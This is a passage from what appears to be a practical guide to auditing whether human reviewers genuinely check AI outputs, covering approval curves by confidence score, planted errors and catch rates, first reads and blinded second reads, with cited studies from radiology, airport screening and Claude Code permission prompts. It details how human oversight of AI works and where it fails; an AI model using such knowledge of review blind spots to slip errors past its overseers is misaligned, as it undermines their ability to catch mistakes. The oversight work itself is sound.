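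If confidence runs opposite to accuracy, a good reviewer's approval rate should fall as confidence rises, and a rising curve is a bad sign. In the first ten rounds of an experiment by Li and Steyvers, people shown reversed confidence scores accepted 68% of the AI's wrong answers but only 51% of its right ones. Most of them improved with feedback, but 44% never properly learned to distrust high scores. Anyone plotting their early decisions by confidence would have seen approval rise and might have mistaken this for good reviewing. Plotting approval against measured accuracy avoids this mistake.

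Mixing outputs from different models in one queue causes a related problem. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran alongside the tests on financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% stated confidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. A good reviewer would approve fewer of Gemini's answers, but a single curve based on confidence would not show this difference because both models' answers would fall in the top confidence group. The auditor should draw a separate curve for each model.

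### Errors that are hard to catch

Approval can also stay flat because the reviewer finds errors harder to spot where the AI is unsure. A blurred scan or a missing page can cause difficulty for both. If the careful reviewer still catches 70% of errors at high confidence but only 30% at low confidence, approval rises by about 7 points from low to high confidence instead of 23. If the catch rate at low confidence drops to 13%, approval is flat even though the reviewer is examining every output.

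*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote code. They were not rubber-stamping, since they ran tests and inspected the results, but defects still got through. They never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed.

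Under this explanation the reviewer is not careless, but the review is no safer. At a catch rate of 13%, about 70 errors in the 200 low-confidence outputs get through, whatever the reason. The remedy is different, though, because telling reviewers to concentrate will not help them see what the screen does not show. They may need the source documents, more time, a specialist or better tests.

To find out whether this is the cause, the auditor can give a sample of the missed errors, mixed with correct outputs, to experienced colleagues who have plenty of time and don't know what the reviewer decided. If the colleagues miss the same errors, the material probably explains the misses. If they find most of the errors quickly, the material doesn't explain them, although the workload might. Seeded errors, covered in the next section, allow a more controlled version of this check.

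### When the slope becomes a target

Reviewers who know that managers want to see more rejections at low confidence can produce them without reading the outputs. If they reject every third low-scoring output, they approve about 67% of those outputs, close to the careful reviewer's 69%. A fixed override target invites the same behaviour, and a target for the slope is no harder to meet if reviewers can see the score.

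Gaming of this kind can leave an organisation worse off than open rubber-stamping. If reviewers approve all 200 low-confidence outputs, 80 of the final decisions are wrong. If they instead reject 62 at random, they approve about 55 wrong outputs and reject about 37 correct ones, for a total of about 92 mistakes. Random rejection adds mistakes whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Whether it also adds harm depends on how harmful a wrong rejection is compared with a wrong approval.

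Reviewers may also do this in good faith. A manager who says "be tougher on the low scores" may want staff to look harder, but staff may think they should reject more. If the organisation does want to reject everything below a certain score, software can apply that rule without reviewers, and the organisation should not describe the result as human review.

One safeguard is to have reviewers give a specific reason for each override, such as a figure that disagrees with the source document, and to check a random sample of these reasons. "Low confidence" does not count as a reason, because it applies equally to correct outputs with the same score. Organisations should also avoid setting individual targets for the slope, because a reviewer who receives an unusually good batch would have to reject correct outputs to meet the target.

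### Separating judgment from the score

An auditor can hide the score, randomise its display, or compare right and wrong outputs that have the same score. Each approach gives different results for the careful reviewer and the score-following one:

| Approach | Careful reviewer | Score-following reviewer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the score | Approval still rises by about 23 points | The curve goes flat | Reviewers lose a useful warning |
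| Show the score on a random half of outputs | Similar rise with and without it | Approval rises only where the score appears | About four times as many decisions |
| Compare outputs with equal scores | Rejects wrong outputs far more often than right ones | Rejects both equally often | Reference answers for approvals as well as overrides |

Hiding the score is the simplest of these. The software still records it, but reviewers don't see it, so they can't follow it or use it to fill a quota. The score also has to be removed from colour bands and the order of the queue, because reviewers will soon notice if the least certain outputs still come first. Other clues, such as hedged wording in the output, may remain.

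Hiding the AI's confidence score takes away information that can help reviewers. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence levels became more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. People in the dots experiment improved in the same way by using the score alone, so this result does not show that participants were judging the cases better. But a drop in wrong decisions is valuable whatever causes it. An organisation that hides the score should do so for a limited period and arrange a second check of low-confidence outputs during the test.

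The benefit of displaying a score also varies. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether the person knew something that could make up for the model's errors. In their own experiments on rain forecasts and loans, they adjusted the displayed probabilities because people tend to misjudge very high and very low ones. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely, but the trust they reported did not change. Asking reviewers how much they rely on the score is therefore a poor substitute for testing their reliance.

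To measure how much difference the score makes, an auditor can have the software randomly show or hide it for each output, then draw one curve for outputs with the score and another for outputs without it. Because the same people review both kinds during the same weeks, changes in staff or caseload can't explain a difference between the curves. But each curve uses only half of the decisions, and the difference between two slopes is less certain than either slope, so the standard error doubles. Detecting an effect of 23 points would take roughly 190 decisions at each level, compared with 47 for a single curve. Reviewers will also notice that some scores are missing and may guess why.

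Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a similar experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and requiring cash bail. In a random subset of hearings, the judge received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of the hearings where it was withheld and 75.5% of those where the judge saw it, an increase of 5.6 points. The accuracy of the decisions did not significantly improve. The experiment varied whether the judge saw a whole recommendation, based on the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, rather than a confidence score. But it shows that a working institution can randomise what a decision-maker sees, and that doing so can reveal an increase in agreement without a matching gain in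 accuracy. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Testing within confidence levels requires no change to the interface and can use past decisions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal version that tests whether experts know anything that an algorithm's inputs leave out. The researchers applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score could be calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts and checked whether swapping their admission decisions would add or remove errors. If the doctors were using only those facts, swaps should remove errors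 about as often as they add them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only 2 would have removed them, so the doctors were clearly using other information.

An auditor can do the same with AI outputs by pairing each wrong output with a right one that has the same confidence score. Pairs in which the reviewer approved both or rejected both are uninformative. Among the 80 pairs available at low confidence, the careful reviewer would reject only the wrong output in about 53 and only the right output in about one. The score-following reviewer would make each of these choices in about 17 pairs. Even 20 pairs would usually be enough to tell the two reviewers apart, since the expected counts would be about 13 and 0 for the careful reviewer and about 4 and 4 for the score-following one.

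The expense comes from getting reference answers for approvals as well as overrides. A good result shows only that the reviewer used some information besides the score, and that information might be just the type of case. If the AI is worse at disputed claims than at routine ones, a reviewer could reject disputed claims at random and still do better than chance. Pairing outputs of the same type guards against this.

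The result also doesn't measure how good the decisions were. The emergency doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting only patients with a risk score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors were deliberately cautious, and they admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need admission, compared with 73% under the rule.

If the log contains no confidence scores, the auditor can match cases on the information the algorithm had. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapted the test this way to check whether college advisers' choices about which students to help predicted the students' later results beyond what the administrative data could explain. Matching is difficult when the AI works from long documents or images, because few cases are alike. Organisations with such systems will usually find it easier to start recording confidence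 scores.

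## Planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch

An approval curve gives an upper limit on how good a review could be, but that limit is loose where errors are rare. In the 1,000-decision audit, the team rejected 10 of the 500 high-confidence outputs, about 25 of which were wrong. The team could have caught anywhere from none to 40% of those errors. Narrowing that range with reference answers would take about 20 checks per error found. Planting errors takes less work because the auditor already knows which outputs are wrong.

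### Designing the test

The AI's own past mistakes make the most realistic seeded errors, and an auditor who has collected reference answers will already have some. If there are too few, the auditor can alter correct outputs to imitate the AI's usual mistakes, for example by replacing a figure with one from the wrong year's accounts. Some seeded errors should be omissions of important information, because reviewers miss those too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

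The planted errors should cover outputs with low, middle and high confidence scores, with the same kinds of error at each level. An output altered to contain an error keeps its original score. If reviewers catch wrong dates in high-confidence outputs but miss them in low-confidence ones, the low-confidence material is probably harder to check.

Software then places the seeds in the ordinary queue at random times, with normal formatting, case numbers and attachments. It should add some known-correct outputs in the same way. These show how often reviewers reject correct outputs, and they keep reviewers from treating anything unusual about a file as a sign of an error.

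An approved seed must not cause a letter to be sent, a payment to be made or a record to be changed. A hidden field marks each seed so that the software can block it after approval, and the organisation should test this block before using the first seed. If a seed is an altered version of a live case, the original output has to go to another reviewer at once so that the test doesn't delay the decision for the person concerned.

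Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, describe a test with most of these features, although it measured how well radiologists read mammograms, not how well they reviewed AI outputs. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They gave the cases fictitious names and numbers and kept the results out of official reports. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on one of these cases learned at that point that it was a test. None reported recognising an inserted case beforehand. Together they missed 30% of the cancers and flagged 20% of the healthy cases. (Whether anyone may plant AI errors in live patient care is a question for the section on clinical care.)

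### Calculating the catch rate

Suppose an auditor plants 50 errors among the team's high-confidence outputs and the reviewers reject 10. The catch rate is 20%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, shows how far chance could have moved it:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 10 of 50 planted errors caught (p = 0.20, n = 50, z = 1.96), the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 11% to 33%. That rules out the 40% that the approval figures allowed, and it is far below the careful reviewer's 70%. With only two of ten caught, the interval would run from 6% to 51%, too wide to rule out 40%.

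Planting errors at several confidence levels also exposes reviewers who follow the score. The next table shows how many errors each kind of reviewer from the earlier examples would catch on average.

| Confidence | Seeded errors | Careful | Score-following | Rejects 2% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 17 or 18 | about 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Middle | 25 | 17 or 18 | 4 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
| High | 25 | 17 or 18 | about 2 | 0 or 1 |

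The score-following reviewer catches eight of the 25 errors planted in low-confidence outputs (32%), but this is little evidence of skill because the reviewer also rejects 31% of correct outputs at that confidence level.

Results for individual reviewers need more caution. If each reviewer sees five planted errors, about 16% of careful reviewers will miss three or more by chance, so three misses are not enough to accuse anyone of rubber-stamping. Only about one careful reviewer in 400 would miss all five.

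### A planted command in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask for permission to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but the figure can't establish that, because most commands are safe and careful reviewers would approve them too. The higher rejection rate for plans can't establish it either, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

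Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the dangerous command shown to each tester was a seeded error. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. 143 of them refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with an interval of about 12% to 16%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later, so the timing of a seeded error can change the result considerably.

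The testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Real users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused safe commands about as rarely, they were at least slightly better than chance at picking out the dangerous one.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the study whether a few people were reliably careful or everyone was occasionally careful. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product change to defend. A similar result from outside researchers, with people working on their own code, would be more convincing.

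### Choosing errors of the right difficulty

Auditors learn a lot from an obvious error only when reviewers miss it. The Claude Code result is worrying because the command was clearly dangerous. If the testers had caught 95% of the commands, the result would have been weak evidence that they could find subtle errors.

The catch rate can depend heavily on which errors are planted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers reviewed an AI agent's code containing silent defects, which are errors that pass the supplied checks. They found and fixed 28 of 71 (39%). Nine of the 12 who received a billing program that ignored refunds fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. The pilot study had not revealed this difference. An auditor comparing two teams, or the same team in two periods, should therefore use the same mix of planted errors and report the catch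 rate for each type.

Airports address the same problem with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the picture learns immediately that it was fictional. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that managers must review the results monthly. Officers who identify too few of the images must attend remedial training, and the target score is secret. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

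Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected images. They asked 51 screeners to judge how realistic a sample of 600 images was. The screeners considered about a third unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through something else in the bag or lay where no terrorist would hide it. Such images should be easier to spot than real threats, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected images also do well in a certification test.

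The screeners found fault with 65% of the images that the software had projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in bags and suitcases. The setting may also matter for errors planted in AI outputs. A wrong figure is likely to look more natural in a long report with many tables than in a two-line summary.

US airports also run covert tests in which role players carry prohibited items through checkpoints. These test the whole process, unlike projected images, which test only the person at the screen. An organisation could run a similar test by submitting a fictitious claim with a forged invoice to see whether the AI flags it, whether it reaches a reviewer and whether the reviewer rejects it. A high score on planted images does not guarantee good results elsewhere. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% among baggage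 screeners, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%.

An auditor can check whether seeds are too easy by comparing miss rates. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. If reviewers miss 30% of the seeds, but checks on a random sample of outputs show that they miss 60% of the AI's own errors, the ratio is 2. Ghanem takes a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots, which can happen when a person reads the AI's answer before forming a view. It could also mean that the seeds are too obvious. Either way, the 70% catch rate on seeds overstates how many of the AI's own errors reviewers catch.

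Seeds can also be too hard, and having experienced colleagues reread the missed ones can reveal this. Evans and colleagues later had six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in daily work, so poor images probably don't explain those misses. Each of the other eight was found by at least one of them, which suggests that those were harder but still visible.

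### Review time and activity logs

Most organisations already record how long reviewers spend on each output, and the programmers' results suggest that these times are worth examining. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they had caught it. In 79% of misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

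Reviewers who found the defects may have taken longer partly because they also had to fix them, since the recorded time covers the whole task. The difference in time therefore doesn't show that slower review would have caught the defects. To measure checking time, an auditor should record the time until the reviewer's first correction or decision, not the time until the case closes.

Short reviews can also be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, presents a theoretical model in which a reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. The best checking time is:

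checking time = k × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = k/(c − r)

Here q is the AI's error rate, k is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, c is the number of minutes of later work a missed error causes, and r is the time needed to fix an error. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, c is 600 and r is 10, so q₀, the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time, is about 0.85%. The reviewer should check for about 19 minutes when 40% of outputs are wrong, 9 minutes when 5% are wrong, and less than a minute when 1% are wrong.

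The exact minutes depend on the model's assumptions, including that reviewers know the error rate. Under the model, reviewers who adjust their effort to the risk should spend longer on low-confidence outputs than on high-confidence ones of similar length. A reviewer who spends four seconds on both adds support to other evidence of rubber-stamping. Spending longer on the low-confidence outputs shows more effort, but doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer catches more errors.

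Activity logs have a similar weakness, because an entry that records only that the reviewer ran a test doesn't distinguish a generic test from one that would expose the defect. People did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, yet most defects remained. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. These checks might not have exposed the refund error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

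On tasks where they resolved the defect, programmers spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with about 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so software that counts clicks and keystrokes as engagement could rate the most careful reviewers lowest. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished successes from failures.

Logs are most useful for showing what a reviewer could not have done. If approving a claim properly requires reading a medical report, and the log shows that the reviewer never opened it, the reviewer could not have based the approval on the report. An auditor can use such records to decide where to plant errors or check more approvals.

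### Rare errors and the effect of planting more

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets went from 50% of trials to 1%. The radiologists similarly missed 30% of the planted cancers in daily work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, but 12% of the same cancers in the session where half did. The session differed from daily work in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

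*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker than the average estimate.

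In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for rare or common targets and concluded instead that drifting attention caused most of the misses. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than telling people to be stricter.

The effect implies that reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. A catch rate measured when 40% of outputs were wrong may be too high once only 5% are. The auditor should therefore measure the catch rate separately for high-confidence outputs and repeat the test after a major model update.

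The effect also complicates the test, because planting errors makes errors more common. Adding 50 planted errors to the team's 500 high-confidence outputs would raise the error rate from 5% to nearly 14%, which might make reviewers more alert. Spreading the same 50 over 5,000 outputs would raise it only to about 6%, but the test would take ten times as long. Evans and colleagues accepted a long test for this reason.

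*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted targets improve detection. Students searched for two rare letters among similar ones, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection on the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection of the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the increase for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been chance. Planting only wrong dates might therefore help an organisation's reviewers catch wrong dates but do little for other errors.

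The task just before a seed may also affect whether reviewers catch it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a task where the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the drop is tentative, but it is a reason to place seeds at random rather than in clusters.

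An auditor can check whether the test has changed reviewers' behaviour by comparing how often they override ordinary outputs before and during it. If the override rate for low-confidence outputs rises from 3% to 10% when planting begins, and the AI hasn't become less accurate, the share of planted errors caught probably overstates how well reviewers caught errors before. This matters less if the organisation intends to keep planting errors permanently, because the measured rate then describes its normal practice.

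Anyone planting errors should still check whether reviewers start rejecting more correct outputs. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but the letters in their task were easy to tell apart. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The only one that worked added bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

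### Consent, deception and trust

A seeded-error test requires some deception, because reviewers must not know which outputs are fake. They can still know that the programme exists. The radiologists had given written consent to take part, and airport screeners know that their machines project fictional threats. An organisation can likewise tell reviewers that it will plant errors over the coming year, how it will use the results and who will see them, without revealing which outputs are fake or when they will appear.

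Announcing the programme may make reviewers more careful for a while, but that is usually a smaller problem than having someone discover a secret one. Reviewers who feel tricked may treat every strange output as a test, and may let a real error through because they believe someone else is already dealing with it. They may also start looking for signs of planting instead of errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise this concern about screeners, some of whom recognise projected images because they look artificial.

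How the organisation uses the results will affect trust too. It should report team results first and avoid disciplining anyone over a few misses. Reviewers should be able to challenge a seed, because some planted "errors" will be defensible answers. Managers also have to collect the results in full. GAO found that some US airports had not sent complete threat image projection data to the national database, which limited the data's use for improving training.

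Reviewers should eventually learn which planted errors they missed. Becker and colleagues found that planting targets helped even without feedback, but they recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, because a person who never notices a planted target doesn't learn that such targets occur. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a stronger low-prevalence effect, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Telling reviewers about the planted errors, without sending a message after every correct approval, is consistent with both findings. During a measurement period, even feedback on planted errors should wait until the end, because telling reviewers about one puts them on guard for the next.

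If an organisation or its staff won't accept planted errors, reviewers can instead record their initial judgment before they see the AI's answer, which requires no deception.

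## Comparing reviewers' own judgments with the AI's

A reviewer who approves a wrong output may have deferred to the AI or made the same mistake independently. A seeded-error test counts both as misses. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know what the reviewer would have answered without the AI. The auditor can get this from a first read, in which the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's output.

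### Collecting a first read

The reviewer records an answer to the case before seeing the AI's output. The software then locks that answer and displays the AI's, and the reviewer gives a final answer. Psychologists developed this sequence to study how people take advice from one another, and it is now the usual design in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found it in 20 of 22 studies. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the AI's output and both of the reviewer's answers in clinical evaluations, and looking for changes from correct to incorrect as well as corrections.

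The form should have no preselected answer, because a reviewer could submit it without making a judgment. The software also has to hide the confidence score and any colour coding until the reviewer has answered. If the output is a letter or a long summary, reviewers are unlikely to want to write their own version first, so the form can ask only for the main conclusion, such as whether to pay a claim.

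Suppose an AI system recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 insurance claims and is right about 900. The reviewer's first answers are right for 840. The table shows how the two sets of answers combine.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement | 780 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction | 24 |
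| Right | Wrong | Right | Error caught | 51 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | 40 |

The reviewer approved 49 wrong outputs. In nine of those cases, the reviewer switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in the other 40, the reviewer had already made the same mistake as the AI. Warning this reviewer to trust the AI less would do little about those 40 errors, but training or better documents might help.

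Reviewers and the AI can often be wrong on the same cases. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays, some with an AI system's diagnosis and some without. On images that the AI got right, physicians were right 45% of the time alone and 64% with the AI's diagnosis. On images that the AI got wrong, they were right only 24% of the time alone and 27% with the AI's diagnosis. The wrong diagnoses did not make these physicians less accurate, although Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians trust AI predictions too much. The images that the AI got wrong were probably hard for everyone. The estimates are rough, with margins of about 15 points on the figures for wrong diagnoses.

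### Two measures of switching

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures that use only the cases where the first answer and the AI's answer differ and one of them is right:

switching to correct advice = helpful switches ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

keeping a correct answer = errors caught ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

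They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The reviewer in the example scores 96 out of 120, or 80%, on the first and 51 out of 60, or 85%, on the second. The measures leave out cases where the reviewer already agreed with the AI because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on it.

The next table compares this reviewer with three others who start from the same first answers.

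| Reviewer | Approval rate | Switches to correct advice | Keeps a correct answer | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 92.5% | 80% | 85% | 51 | 24 | 927 |
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Never changes an answer | 82% | 0% | 100% | 60 | 120 | 840 |
| Adopts the AI's answer in a random 80% of disagreements | 96.4% | 80% | 20% | 12 | 24 | 888 |

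The first reviewer approves more than nine outputs in ten and does well on both measures. In most of those approvals, the reviewer had independently reached the AI's answer. The final decisions are also more accurate than the AI's alone, because the reviewer rejects more wrong outputs than correct ones. Schemmer and colleagues derive the same condition for a person and an AI together to outperform the AI alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting this condition means they also outperform the person alone. The reviewer who never changes their own answer catches the most errors but also rejects 120 correct outputs, and has the worst results.

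An auditor has to read the two measures together. A reviewer who switches at random gives up right answers as often as wrong ones, so their two percentages add up to about 100, whereas the first reviewer's add up to 165.

By this standard, the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures looks less encouraging than they suggest. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI system's answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. People who saw only the AI's answer switched 29.6% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer 71.9% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that people abandoned 28.1% of their correct answers, almost the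 same as the 29.6% of wrong answers they abandoned. They mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Those first answers were right only 55.5% of the time, so they had little basis for doing better.

A second group used an interface that highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. This group switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and kept 69.5% of its correct answers. These rates add up to 108, which indicates a slight ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

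Changing how the AI's advice is displayed can also make people switch to its answer more often without making them better at telling when they should. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they listed only the factors behind the AI's answer. But people who saw examples also kept fewer of their own correct answers than those who saw no explanation. An auditor who tracked only how often people accepted correct advice would have judged the examples an improvement.

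Counting harmful switches and missed corrections can also suggest the wrong remedy. The reviewer in the last row of the table made 48 harmful switches and missed 24 corrections, which looks like too much reliance on the AI, yet adopting every AI answer would have been more accurate (900 right instead of 888). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published experiments. They propose asking how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would adopt the AI's answer when it differs from the reviewer's own. If the reviewer cannot tell good advice from bad, the ideal decision-maker would adopt it every time, because the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements.

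Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into the loss from adopting the AI's answer too often or too rarely and the loss from adopting it in the wrong cases. They measure both by their effect on results, so a wrong choice counts for less when two answers were equally plausible than when the evidence clearly favoured one. For an audit, the second loss matters more, because a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad catches errors only by chance, however often they override the AI.

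Both switching measures need a lot of data. The 1,000 claims contained only 60 cases where the reviewer was right and the AI wrong, and a rate of 51 out of 60 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 92%. A reviewer with 100 claims would have about six such cases. The auditor can find more by collecting first reads mainly on low-confidence outputs, where the AI is wrong more often.

### How a first read changes the review

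People may treat an AI's answer differently if they have just committed to their own before seeing it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the beginning, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

The eight radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the group that saw the AI's assessment from the start. On findings with the most reliable reference answers, the group that answered first was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.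 Still, the AI was more accurate overall than either group, so keeping a first answer was often a mistake. Some trials with physicians also found no benefit from a first read, as the section on clinical care explains.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their experiment, where people may have taken so little correct advice because they were attached to their first answer. Confidence probably adds to the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people adopted the AI's answer less often when they were surer of their own. That result comes from only 27 people and 206 disagreements, but it is a good reason to ask reviewers to rate their confidence with each first read.

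The time a first read adds is harder to predict. The radiologists who answered first took no longer than the others, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster than the others and over-relied on it more. Without time pressure, neither difference appeared. A first read may therefore add the most time in a busy office, where staff would otherwise use the AI's answer as a shortcut.

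Reviewers who do well on a first-read test may still not judge independently when they see the AI's answer first. An auditor can check by having the software request first reads on a random share of outputs and comparing approval rates with and without them. Suppose a team approves 97% of low-confidence outputs in ordinary review but 70% of those with a first read. The radiologists' results suggest that the change of order alone would account for only a few points of the drop. The rest would mean that the team can disagree with the AI but usually doesn't in ordinary review.

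Not everyone needs a long test. Swaroop and colleagues could predict how much people over-relied on the AI in the second half of a session from how much they had over-relied in the first half.

### Blinded second reads

In a blinded second read, a colleague answers a sample of cases that the reviewer has already decided, without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. Because the original reviewer does nothing differently, the comparison describes the review as it normally happens. The auditor can even use this method on last year's cases.

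The team in the 1,000-decision audit approved 97% of low-confidence outputs. Suppose it has two colleagues each answer the same 100 of those cases. Their answers match the AI's 58% of the time and each other's 85% of the time. People doing this work evidently tend to agree with one another and often disagree with the AI, so a team making its own judgments should have overridden far more than 3% of the outputs.

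The second colleague matters because experts can disagree even without AI. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each X-ray independently. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers had favoured difficult images. If the two colleagues had agreed with each other only 60% of the time, their 58% agreement with the AI would be weak evidence about the AI or the team.

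A colleague's disagreement with the AI does not always mean that the reviewer should have overridden it. Two drug doses can both be acceptable, and a reviewer may reasonably approve one they would not have chosen. Blinded readers can record the full range of answers they would accept.

Second reads cannot show what the original reviewer thought, so they cannot separate that reviewer's harmful switches from shared errors. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers with a statistical model of how people decide without AI, but the estimate would probably be poor for any individual. An audit can sensibly use blinded reads to find out whether a team's approvals look implausible, then first reads to find out why. Blinded reads can also contribute to the reference answers that the audit needs anyway.

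### Testing whether people know something the algorithm doesn't

The matched-pair comparison described earlier is a simple version of a test by Alur and colleagues for whether people's decisions contain useful information missing from the algorithm's inputs.

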